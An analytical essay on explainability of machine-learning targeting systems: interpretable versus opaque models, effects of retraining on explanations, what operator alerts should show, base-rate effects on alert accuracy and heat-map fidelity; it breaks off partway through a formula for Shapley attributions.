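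Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to interpret. She criticises a chart in DARPA's call for proposals that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. She mainly argues that people who can understand a model notice faults in the data and correct them. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results and fixing the data brought larger gains, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) goes further and argues that the trade-off is an artefact of how people design models.

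One reply to Rudin's argument, made in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), is that readable models take more work, since specialists have to build their knowledge of the subject into them. Another is that nobody has rigorously defined what makes a model interpretable, as *No silver bullet* points out. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the example of additive models, which add up one curve for each input or one surface for each pair of inputs. People regard these models as transparent, but in practice the surfaces can be so irregular that nobody can check them against what they know.

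The evidence for Rudin's view depends a good deal on the type of data. She is largely right about tables, where each column already means something. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but not by much.

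However, the average can hide large losses on individual datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1 on seven tabular datasets. A single decision tree came within 0.02 of a leading opaque method on one dataset but scored 0.45 against 0.64 on another. The paper's own model, a network whose features its developers describe with written rules, stayed within about 0.02 of the opaque method on six datasets and was 0.06 behind on the seventh. So a readable model can do nearly as well, but an engineer may have to try more than one to find it.

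The gap is harder to close for images, because a pixel means nothing by itself and someone has to supply the meaningful parts. Concept bottleneck models do this by first scoring named concepts, such as "tracks" or "long tube", and then working out the label from those scores alone. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents an improved version that still trails two opaque methods, by about 2.4 and 3.5 per cent. It also reports that such models can remain quite accurate when the "concepts" are 512 random words, so good accuracy doesn't show that the stated reasons mean anything. Other versions regain accuracy by also using information outside the named concepts, but according to Barez and colleagues, people can't interpret that information.

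Prototype models compare parts of a new image with stored examples. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, cites several studies in which prototype models performed as well as opaque ones, though they were more complicated to design and train. Of the 22 classification studies it covers, 17 explained their results by pointing to such parts or to similar cases, compared with 9 of 52 studies on other tasks. None of the 27 studies on outlining objects in an image did so. This gap matters for targeting because the software has to locate a truck before it can identify it.

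These comparisons come from civilian data, and the gaps may be different on a battlefield. Still, they suggest that an opaque model is hardest to justify for the list of suspects, where the final step works on something like a table and the need for reasons is greatest. A readable final step would let an analyst see how much each input counted, but many of the inputs would remain unreadable because networks produce them from images, speech and text.

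### How far researchers can read a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside trained networks. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a much longer list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, and they have extracted millions of features from large language models. Barez and colleagues report that many of these are clearer than single units, and that some change the model's behaviour when researchers turn them up or down.

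Results for images are less encouraging. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models. The autoencoders reconstructed the models' activity well, accounting for at least 89 per cent of its variation. To test whether the features made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of image patches that activated a feature, then asked it to name the concept and predict how strongly the feature would respond to other patches. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. Poor descriptions of the patches may explain some of the low scores. A small user study found that people's scores tended to agree with the language model's, but it covered only two features. Perhaps more worrying, the standard measures of interpretability were mostly inconsistent with one another,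 so researchers can't yet say with confidence which features a person would understand.

Another approach is to look for a circuit, the set of connections that a network uses for a particular task. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, did this for vision transformers. To find the circuit for "zebra", they used software to make copies of zebra pictures with the zebra replaced by background. They then went through the connections one by one, replacing the signal in each with the signal from the zebra-free copy, and discarded the connection if the zebra score barely changed. In one model, fewer than 10 per cent of the connections were enough for nearly full accuracy. Similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more connections than unrelated ones.

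The researchers also used circuits to correct a fault. Some models that match pictures to words will name whatever is written on an object instead of the object itself. Large text added to pictures misled one such model 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers suppressed the circuit they held responsible, the error rate fell to under 3 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the circuit was part of the cause.

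Such a circuit is still some way from a reason that an operator could use. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different pictures, the circuits shared only about 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections. They think the network has several overlapping routes to the same answer. If so, there may be no single correct account of how it gets there. Their method also deliberately ignores the background, which is the same in both copies of each picture. If a classifier recognised launchers partly by their concrete pads, the pads would not show up in the circuit, although an operator would need to know about them.

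*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the field's methods as largely limited to small or simplified models. That is less true now for extracting features, but tracing full computations still takes a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues report that for a language model with nine billion weights, just training one of the tools can take thousands of hours on graphics processors. Most of the work is on language models. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls the study of vision transformers "still emerging", and there are few large studies of modern convolutional networks, which remain common in object detection.

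Barez and colleagues also warn that a sparse autoencoder is only a stand-in for the network. It may contain features the network doesn't use, and failing to find a shortcut in the stand-in doesn't prove that the network has none. The tools can stop working without warning when the inputs change, as they would when a system moves to a new theatre. Researchers have hardly tested the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

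For now, these methods are most useful to developers, who have weeks to look for a fault before a system reaches the field. An operator who wants to know why a particular truck scored 0.81 is more likely to get an answer from faster methods that estimate which parts of the image affected the score, without tracing how the network used them.

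## What changes when the system keeps learning

An explanation of why a truck scored 0.81 applies only to the version of the model that produced the score. If engineers retrain the model, the same picture may score 0.81 again for a different reason. Test results have the same limit, and so does what an operator has learned from months of watching the system.

### How an update works

Retraining adjusts the weights by the same rule as the original training, here for a single example:

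new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the error on the current training example would grow if that weight increased. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore reduces that error. The rule does nothing to preserve the model's behaviour on other examples.

In periodic retraining, engineers apply the rule many times to new examples and can test the result before they release it. In learning in use, the software applies the rule while the system is operating, so consecutive outputs may come from different weights. Usually nobody in the field supplies correct labels, so the software needs a substitute for the error. One common method adjusts the model to make its own outputs more confident. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues,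 2026) includes this method in a large comparison. The method can help if the model is mostly right, but it can also make the model more confident in its mistakes.

### The same score for a different reason

Suppose a very simple model looks for two cues in a picture of a truck: a long shape on the truck bed (x₁) and a second vehicle parked alongside (x₂). Each x is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't. The score is the logistic function of

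z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1.5

which means 1 / (1 + e^−z), a number between 0 and 1. In version 1 the weights are 2.0 and 0.5, so a truck with both cues has z = 1.0 and scores 0.73.

Now the enemy starts covering its launchers, which hides the long shape, and civilian lorries start carrying pipes through the area. Analysts label the new pictures and engineers retrain the model, keeping the constant at −1.5. With the usual measure of error, each update adds the step size times (correct answer − score) to the weight of every cue that is present. A covered launcher with a vehicle beside it should score 1 but scores 0.27, so with a step size of 0.1, the second weight rises by 0.073. A pipe lorry on its own should score 0 but scores 0.62, so the first weight falls by 0.062. After enough of these pictures, the engineers have version 2, with weights of 0.8 and 1.7.

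| Cues in the picture | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Long shape only | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Second vehicle only | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A truck with both cues scores the same as before, but the main reason for the score is now the vehicle beside it. If the software draws a box around anything that scores above 0.5, an operator who learned version 1 will expect a box around any truck with a long shape. Version 2 draws no box around an uncovered launcher standing alone, and the operator may conclude from the empty screen that nothing is there. When a box appears around a truck parked next to another, the operator may assume that the software has found a long shape.

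Version 2 may well be the better model for the new conditions, but the operator's knowledge is out of date, and a test might not reveal this. If every test picture shows either both cues or neither, the two versions get identical results.

### Reasons to update, and what can go wrong

Armed forces have good reason to update their models, because a model can perform much worse when the data it receives in use differ from its training data. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. It can result from a new theatre, a different season, a new camera or an enemy changing how its vehicles look.

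The drop can be large. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, tested a standard image classifier on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of objects in varied poses and against varied backgrounds. It got 22 per cent right. A network of the same design that they had trained on ObjectNet itself got 73 per cent. (The two tests were not set up in quite the same way, so the comparison is rough.)

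But learning new things can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting. Elisha and colleagues also measured this, by training networks to recognise 200 bird species in ten batches. One standard method kept 1,000 old pictures and trained on them again alongside the new ones. Accuracy on earlier batches still fell by an average of 14 percentage points from its best, and final accuracy was 64 per cent, against 83 per cent for a network that learned all the species together. The researchers' own method cut the loss to 5 points and reached 80 per cent. A targeting model that engineers update to recognise a new launcher might similarly get worse at recognising ambulances. Retraining on all the old and new data together largely avoids this, but it takes longer, and the force must have kept the old data.

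Protecting old knowledge can also interfere with new learning. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that a network learned later tasks less well when they kept its internal response to old examples from changing.

The system may also help produce the training data for its next version. Suppose it flags 100 trucks, of which 80 are launchers, and hurried analysts confirm all 80 and 15 of the other 20. Almost one in six "launcher" labels in the next training set will be wrong. Launchers that the system missed may be missing from the set too, because nobody looked at them. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, a 2026 study of clinical models, tested an extreme form of this feedback, in which each generation of a model learned only from records that the previous generation had written. The variety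 of pathologies shrank and diagnoses became less reliable. The effect in targeting should be milder, because new sensor data keep coming in and people check at least some of the labels.

Testing won't reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same source. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how researchers used a tool that scores text for toxicity both to label training data for new classifiers and to grade those classifiers. Classifiers that repeated the tool's errors were therefore marked correct. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends one remedy for business software, which is to have the first human reviewer label each case without seeing the machine's answer. If the reviewer and the machine disagree, a second reviewer sees both answers. In targeting, this would take analysts' time, and they would also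 have to label a sample of pictures the software had not flagged.

### Explanations before and after an update

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that explanations often change more than accuracy does. To try to prevent this, some training methods save a heat map for each old example, shading the parts of the picture that mattered to the output, and penalise the network if its later maps differ. Elisha and colleagues point out that if the network was already relying on the background when the map was saved, the penalty preserves that mistake. They instead had a language model list visible parts of each object, such as a curved beak, and used separate software to find those parts in the pictures. In a test with misleading noise in the images, their method reached 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 31 per cent for a method that preserved old heat maps.

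Retraining can also make a counterfactual explanation untrue. Such an explanation states what would have changed the system's output, for example "without the second vehicle, the system would not have flagged this truck". Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four tabular datasets and then changed the networks in eight ways. Retraining on the same data from different random starting weights altered fewer than 5 per cent of predictions, but on a breast cancer dataset it invalidated half of the counterfactuals from one standard method and 89 per cent of those from another. The most durable method kept more than 99 per cent valid after every kind of change, but its counterfactuals described much larger differences from the actual case. An explanation such as "the system would not have flagged an empty field" will stay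 true after most retraining, but it doesn't help an operator much.

Bahumanya and colleagues compared 16 ways of adapting a model during use, plus a baseline with no adaptation, in 2,958 runs on images of human tissue. They scored how similar the heat maps were before and after adaptation, with 1 meaning no change. The two methods that changed the maps most consistently both keep learning as images arrive, and their scores averaged about 0.90. Another method scored only 0.48 on one convolutional network. Heat maps for transformers hardly changed, but the researchers had frozen most of those networks' layers, so this doesn't show that transformers are inherently more stable.

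The model could get worse without any change in its heat maps, so an operator comparing the maps would have had no warning. One method left the maps unchanged while making the model considerably less accurate and its confidence less reliable. In 54 runs, accuracy held steady but calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right, became clearly worse. Two methods that left the maps unchanged accounted for 51 of those runs.

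Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose that explanations should stay stable when an update barely changes a model's predictions, and report that those from popular methods often don't. This requirement is sensible if the model still relies on the same things. In the truck example, though, predictions would barely change if nearly all trucks had both cues or neither, and an unchanged explanation would be false. A change in an explanation may therefore come from an unstable method or from a real change in the model, and operators can't tell which from stability scores alone.

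### Freezing, approving and recording versions

The simplest response is to freeze the model in the field between releases, which keeps operators' experience with it valid. But a frozen model can't adjust to new conditions. This may sometimes matter little, since none of the adaptation methods that Bahumanya and colleagues tested on tissue samples raised the main measure of accuracy by more than 0.001 on average. However, an enemy who is trying to deceive the model might quickly make a frozen one obsolete.

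Someone then has to approve each new version. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every case where the outputs differ. The cases should include unusual combinations, such as a long shape with no vehicle nearby, because average accuracy can hide changes in how the system handles them. While they wait for approval, units must either keep using a model that no longer suits the conditions or do without it. How many tests a version needs depends on how much of the evidence from the previous version still applies.

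Operators also need to know what changed. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) proposes calculating how much each input contributed in the old version and in the new one, then subtracting. For the truck with both cues, the contribution of the long shape to z falls by 1.2 and that of the second vehicle rises by 1.2. These changes cancel out, so the score stays at 0.73. Hemmat and Fatemi tried the method on 45 pairs of models. In five pairs, where the change was cosmetic, the ten most important inputs were the same before and after. Changes to a model's basic structure produced much larger differences. All the models were older, simpler types, and the researchers changed the models' settings but not their training data, so it is not yet known how well the method works on large image networks after ordinary retraining.

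A figure of minus 1.2 is not much use to an operator. A useful change notice would translate it into words: "This version may miss uncovered launchers standing alone, and it more often flags lorries parked together." Even with a clear notice, operators have to unlearn habits, and if notices arrive every few days, many will probably go unread.

Logging mainly helps investigators. If the system doesn't record which version produced each output, an investigator might run the picture of the truck through version 2, get the same 0.73 and conclude that the second vehicle was the main reason for a strike that version 1 had recommended. A version number and an archive of old models are enough to prevent this if the system is retrained periodically. A system that learns during use has to save its weights, or everything needed to reconstruct them, each time they change. Two copies may also diverge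 after processing different data, so an operator's experience with one may not apply to the other.

Bahumanya and colleagues suggest continuously comparing the adapted model's heat maps with those of the frozen original, which requires no labels. A large difference could prompt a review or a return to the original model. But the comparison would have missed most of the calibration failures they found, so a force using it would also need to check the model's accuracy and confidence.

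### Renewed review and the objection to learning in use

Some updates also require a new legal review of the weapon. The ICRC requires one after a change in how a weapon selects or engages targets, including when machine learning causes the change. Similarly, the *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva, says states should review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects.

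Either test could cover version 2 of the truck model if it controlled a weapon, because it would select different trucks from version 1. But someone who looked only at its average accuracy might call the update minor, particularly if a full review would delay it. Neither provision covers the tool that produces a list of suspects, and a force could retrain that tool every week.

Learning during use makes the problem worse, because the weapon may no longer behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, adviser Neil Davison asks how a user could be reasonably certain that an attack would stay within the law if the weapon were learning to identify targets during use. The ICRC wants states to prohibit such weapons, and perhaps all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. Human supervision would not fully solve this, because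 the supervisor's experience would also be with an earlier version of the system.

The Geneva draft is less strict. It says states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", and it names real-time machine learning as one way this might happen. It would therefore allow some learning in use. The draft is not binding, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a conference in November 2026 left the legal status of any eventual instrument unsettled.

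The draft defines neither "significantly" nor "mission parameters". An adjacent provision on limiting an operation mentions types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, all of which a commander could set without changing the model. Suppose the commander permits attacks on missile launchers, and the weapon's model then changes in flight from version 1 to version 2. The permitted target type is still "missile launchers", but the weapon now responds to lorries parked side by side. On a narrow reading, no mission parameter has changed. To rule out that reading, states would have to make clear that the parameters include whatever the model treats as a launcher.

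## What an explanation for an operator has to contain

A commander who permits attacks on missile launchers depends on operators to notice when the model has labelled something else a launcher. Operators can't do that from the label alone, but they don't need everything the network computed. An item belongs in the explanation if it could change whether the operator accepts the output, rejects it or asks for another look.

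### Why this and not that

Miller (2017) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers in explainable AI have mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He reviewed more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. The finding he stresses most is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil.

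Miller's example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of insects, spiders and similar animals. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the answer is that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. The answer doesn't need to mention eyes or wings. Without a foil, in this case "beetle", the program would have to list everything that makes something a spider. Naming the foil shortens the answer and shows which part of the model the user doesn't understand.

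The foil also determines whether an explanation answers the operator's question. Suppose the explanation on the screen for the label "launcher" is the long shape on the truck bed. That is enough for an operator who wonders why the truck isn't an empty lorry, but not for one who suspects a logging truck, because logs are long too. The second operator needs to know what distinguishes a launcher from a load of logs, for instance that the shape is a single cylinder of even width. The foil can also be another object or an earlier time. An operator may want to know why the system flagged this truck and not the one behind it, or why it changed an object's label from "lorry" to "launcher" in the past hour.

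People often leave the foil unstated. Miller suggests that software could infer it, for example from what is abnormal about the case or from where the user is looking. This is easier in targeting, because testers should already know what the model most often confuses with a launcher. The screen can address that alternative by default and let the operator choose another. Sometimes the answer is that the system has no category for the alternative. In Miller's example, a user asks why the eight-legged animal isn't an octopus, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. If a model's only categories are "launcher", "truck" and "bus", the operator should likewise learn that "logging truck" was never an option.

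Miller also finds that people expect an explanation to pick out one or two causes from very many. This keeps explanations short enough to use, but whoever chooses the causes can make a weak case look strong. He notes that the person explaining and the person listening may have different aims, and that if the aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation may sometimes serve it better than the true one. Giving an operator a convincing but untrue explanation would be disastrous in targeting. Miller also separates explanations from justifications, which are arguments that a decision is good and don't necessarily describe how it was made. A screen that lists only the evidence for "launcher" is close to a justification, so the operator's screen has to show the strongest evidence against it too.

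### The operator's questions

Operators need to know more than why. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, set out what an interface should show about an autonomous system. They start from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their model has three matching levels:

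- Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints that the system took into account.
- Level 3 is the outcome that the system predicts, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes how researchers, advised by Australian defence scientists, turned these levels into a display. Participants in the experiment chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from an automated adviser. The sparse display showed how much weight the adviser gave each capability, such as fuel consumption. The fuller display also showed which vehicle was better on each capability, how the adviser had determined this, which environmental factors it had taken into account, and what effects it predicted they would have.

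Chen and colleagues think that an operator doesn't always need all three levels, and that the proposed action and expected outcome may be enough when time is short. That seems reasonable for choosing a vehicle's route, but in an attack it would leave out the evidence, which the operator has a legal duty to verify.

The three levels also don't directly cover how well the system handles cases like the present one, although Chen and colleagues cite a proposal to display a system's performance and history. Users do ask about this. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) reports interviews about a tool that predicts adverse events in patients. Four participants asked about the tool's performance, and none of them mentioned a standard measure of accuracy. They wanted to know, for instance, which patients it might work less well for.

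In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and a different Miller sort users' questions into nine kinds. Besides "why" and "why not", these cover the training data, the output, the model's performance and its overall logic. The other three are about what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different output, and what could change without affecting the output. The researchers derived the list partly from what existing methods can answer and used it to interview 20 designers at IBM, so it may not cover everything a soldier would ask. For cyber operations, Maathuis adds in *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations* that decision makers need to know which data the system used and when it is likely to fail.

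For an operator with a possible target on the screen, the questions come down to these:

- What is the label, and is it a finding of fact or a legal conclusion?
- What evidence supports it, where did that evidence come from and how old is it?
- How confident is the system, and how often is it right when it is that confident?
- What else could the object be?
- What would change the output?
- Does this case resemble the ones that testers used?
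- What did the system not check, such as whether civilians are nearby?
- Which version of the model produced the output?

Asking what would change the output calls for a counterfactual explanation, which is contrastive in Miller's sense, as *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out.

### Why "95 per cent accurate" can mean 28 per cent

Developers often express a system's confidence as a single percentage. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) considers a screen that shows an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. She asks whether 87 per cent is enough to attack, what the remaining 13 per cent means, and whether the screen should present the figure as certainty or as uncertainty. She thinks the figure makes the operator's decision harder without offering any real reassurance.

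Such a figure can mislead badly. Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects, 20 of them military, and a system classifies 95 per cent of each class correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 950 objects, so "95 per cent accurate" is true. But the operator deals with the 68 alerts, and only 19 of those, or 28 per cent, are correct. The other 49 are civilian objects. (A system that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate.)

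The general formula is

share of alerts that are correct = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

where s is the share of military objects that the system flags, c is the share of civilian objects that it correctly leaves alone, and b is the base rate, the share of all objects that are military. With s and c both at 0.95, the result depends heavily on where the system is working. If one object in five is military, 83 per cent of alerts are correct. If it is one in 500, only about 4 per cent are.

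Good calibration, in which stated confidence matches how often the system is right, doesn't solve this by itself, because it holds only for a mix of objects like the one used to measure it. Suppose testers had used 500 military and 500 civilian objects. The system would have flagged 475 of the military objects and 25 of the civilian ones, so 95 per cent of its alerts would have been correct, and its developers could accurately label each alert "95%". In the area with 20 military objects, alerts from the same model with the same "95%" label are right 28 per cent of the time.

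So the explanation has to include how often alerts at this confidence are right in places like this one. A count such as "19 of the last 68 alerts here were correct" is clearer than a percentage. The count is only as reliable as the checks used to establish which alerts were correct, and a new area won't have a count. Someone would then have to estimate the base rate, and the screen should show how much the share of correct alerts depends on that estimate. The share would be 16 per cent if the true number of military objects were 10 instead of 20, and 44 per cent if it were 40.

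The operator also needs to know what the false alerts usually were. An operator who is told that they were mostly logging trucks knows what to look for, which partly answers Puscas's question about the remaining 13 per cent.

The system is still useful, because it has cut 1,000 objects to 68. If a second, equally accurate source with independent errors also classified one of those objects as military, the chance that the classification is right would rise from 28 to 88 per cent. An operator who has seen only "95%" has little reason to ask for that second source.

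Miller concludes that probabilities explain less well than causes do, but an operator can use both. A track record helps an operator decide how much checking an alert needs, and a cause suggests what to check. There is some experimental support for providing both. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. Displaying its reasoning helped the students use the advice more accurately. Labelling each piece of advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident made no overall difference, because students rejected more of both the bad and the good recommendations when the adviser was less confident. But the labels came without a track record, so the experiment doesn't show how operators would use one.

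### One alert, written twice

Here is a fictional alert as a bare score:

"Missile launcher. Confidence 95%."

The operator can look at the picture and agree or disagree, but has nothing else to go on. The same alert with a full explanation might look like this:

| What the screen shows | What it allows the operator to do |
|---|---|
| **Label:** Vehicle type "missile launcher". No assessment of whether it is a lawful target. | Treat the label as a finding of fact and keep the legal question open. |
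| **Evidence:** One drone image, 38 minutes old. No other source. | Ask for a new image and a second source. |
| **Track record:** 19 of the last 68 alerts at this confidence in this district were correct. | Expect an error until something independent supports the label. |
| **Alternative:** Logging truck, the most common false alert. For "launcher": one shape of even width. Against: no support vehicles in view. | Look for the feature that separates the two, and weigh the evidence against. |
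| **What would change the output:** Without the dark strip beside the truck bed, there would have been no alert. | Check whether the strip is part of the vehicle or the shadow of a tree. |
| **Test conditions:** Few test images had the sun this low. | Rely less on the confidence figure, or wait for better light. |
| **Not checked:** People in or near the vehicle. Use of the building beside it. | Order a separate check for civilians. |
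| **Version:** 2, in use for three days. The track record is from version 1. | Stop assuming that the track record still applies, and look up what changed. |

The importance of each line depends on the others. The version line weakens the track record, which would otherwise be the most useful figure on the screen. The age of the image matters more because the vehicle can move, and the missing check for civilians matters more because nobody has established what the building is for. Showing each item on a separate page would make these connections easy to miss.

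This alert gives the operator reason to look again, whereas the score alone encourages acceptance. If the full explanation instead showed three recent sources and a good record in the same conditions, the operator could accept the label sooner. Similarly, Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise with transparency, since someone who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

The line on what the system did not check is the easiest to get wrong, because an operator can take a blank to mean there is no problem. "No civilians seen", "view blocked" and "not checked" are different findings, and the screen has to distinguish them. Puscas describes a design approach in which the system alerts the operator when it needs input or can't give an answer. The Lieber Institute article on AI and the black box also calls for testers to establish whether a system reliably notifies the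 operator when a software fault, corrupted data or enemy hacking stops it from working as designed. Such notification would be valuable, though operators may be least able to rely on it when the system has been hacked.

### What to leave out

An operator doesn't need the network's weights, the name of its training method or a score to three decimal places. The explanation should also omit the headline accuracy figure, which was true but misleading in the example. It should omit any score that combines how likely the object is to be a launcher with how valuable a launcher would be as a target, because the operator can't tell whether a high score reflects strong evidence or an important target.

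Puscas warns that explanations can overwhelm people with detail, reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, or persuade them when they should check further. Adding information doesn't fix a poor choice of what to show. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter. Puscas blames a display that was too complex yet inadequate and gave the crew the false impression that the airliner was descending towards them. One plain line about how the aircraft was moving might have helped the crew more than much of what was on the screen.

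Facts that hold for every alert, such as how the sensors work, mostly belong in training. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) argues that people who know a task well can manage with basic status information, while those new to it need the reasoning and the forecast. This is sensible while the system stays the same, but after an update even experienced operators can need the reasoning and the forecast again without anyone noticing.

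It is harder to decide whether to hide lines that are usually unremarkable. If every alert carries the same warning about test conditions, operators will stop reading it. Designers could show the warning only in unusual cases, but operators would then have to be able to trust that a case without one is ordinary. That seems acceptable for test conditions if testers have confirmed that the warning works. It is a bad idea for the check on civilians, because civilians could die if the system failed to display the line. According to Puscas, many specialists in how people work with complex systems also doubt that a good interface can make a system simpler, and think it only hides the complexity. Operators should therefore be able to reach whatever the first screen omits in one step.

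### What commanders and investigators need

A commander who must authorise an attack usually receives a case that other people have already checked, and needs to know what those checks were. "Confirmed by an analyst" could mean that the analyst obtained a new image from another sensor, or looked at the old one and agreed. The commander also needs any doubts the operator recorded and the estimate of civilian harm for the proportionality judgement. Details of the image, such as the dark strip beside the truck bed, are needed only if they are still in dispute.

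Before letting a unit use the system, a commander needs to know how many alerts to expect across the whole area, how many will be false, how many real targets the system will miss, and whether there are enough people to check the alerts. In the example, the commander can expect 68 alerts, 49 of them false. If the staff have time to check only 20 properly, the commander should know this before the first alert appears.

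If a weapon will select targets itself, its operator needs the explanation before activating it. In the Article 36 podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users should be able to describe the external conditions that will trigger an attack, though they needn't understand the code. If the only available description is that the weapon attacks things that look like tanks, the speakers don't consider it a meaningful explanation, because it merely restates what the user hopes the weapon will do.

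Investigators have time, and they shouldn't have to depend on someone else's selection of the records. They need the original data, the model version, the outputs of every model that contributed, and the alternatives that the system ranked lower. Puscas distinguishes explaining a decision after the event from showing people what a system is doing in real time. She considers real-time information arguably more valuable in operations, but explanations after the event can improve reviews and users' understanding of the system. According to the Lieber Institute article, when people make mistakes, others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it, but this may not be possible with AI, or not soon enough.

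Investigators also need a record of what the operator's screen displayed, in what order and for how long. Puscas fears that a fully explainable system could shift all the blame for an error onto the operator. If the record covers only what the system had stored, an investigator may conclude that the operator ignored a warning that was two clicks away and never appeared on the screen.

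## How explanations are produced and whether they are true to the model

According to the full alert in the example, there would have been no alert without the dark strip beside the truck bed. To establish that, software has to test how the network's score depends on the picture. Most explanation methods do this after the network has produced its output and without tracing its whole calculation, so they can be wrong about the cause. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what caused the output. Operators can't judge it by eye, because a false explanation may look more sensible than a true one.

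### Heat maps

Many methods produce an attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. For images, operators usually see it as a heat map, with the brightest colour over the parts that contributed most.

One way to make the map, called occlusion, is to cover a small square of the picture with grey, run the network again and record how far the "launcher" score falls. The software then moves the square and repeats. If the score drops from 0.81 to 0.30 when the square covers the truck bed, the truck bed gets a bright patch on the map. Occlusion is easy to understand, but it takes one run per position, and the network may react oddly to a grey square because its training images contained none.

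Gradient methods are faster. They calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The resulting maps tend to be speckled, so one variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps for several noisy copies of the picture. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the score is close to its maximum, a small change to the decisive feature barely changes the score, so that feature gets little colour on the map.

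Grad-CAM, a popular method, works on a late layer of the network. Each pattern that the layer has learned comes with a coarse grid, A, of how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the picture. The software averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight, a, and computes

map = max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …)

The formula gives negative values to parts of the picture that count against the label, then sets those values to zero. The operator therefore sees only the evidence for "launcher".

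The grid limits how much detail the map can show. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covered 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps showed the hand but not the edges of the fingers. In a satellite picture with half-metre pixels, each cell would be eight metres across, about the length of a truck. The map could show that the truck mattered, but not whether the model relied on the truck bed or the strip beside it.

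A map can also highlight the right object but misrepresent what caused the model's decision. If a classifier recognises launchers by their concrete pads, a true map would colour the pad, though it might look broken. Researchers often score maps by how well they match a hand-drawn outline of the object, which would reward a false map that colours the launcher. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes this point and reports separate measures for location and fidelity.

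### Dividing a score into shares

Shapley attributions come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payout fairly among players. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the payout. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

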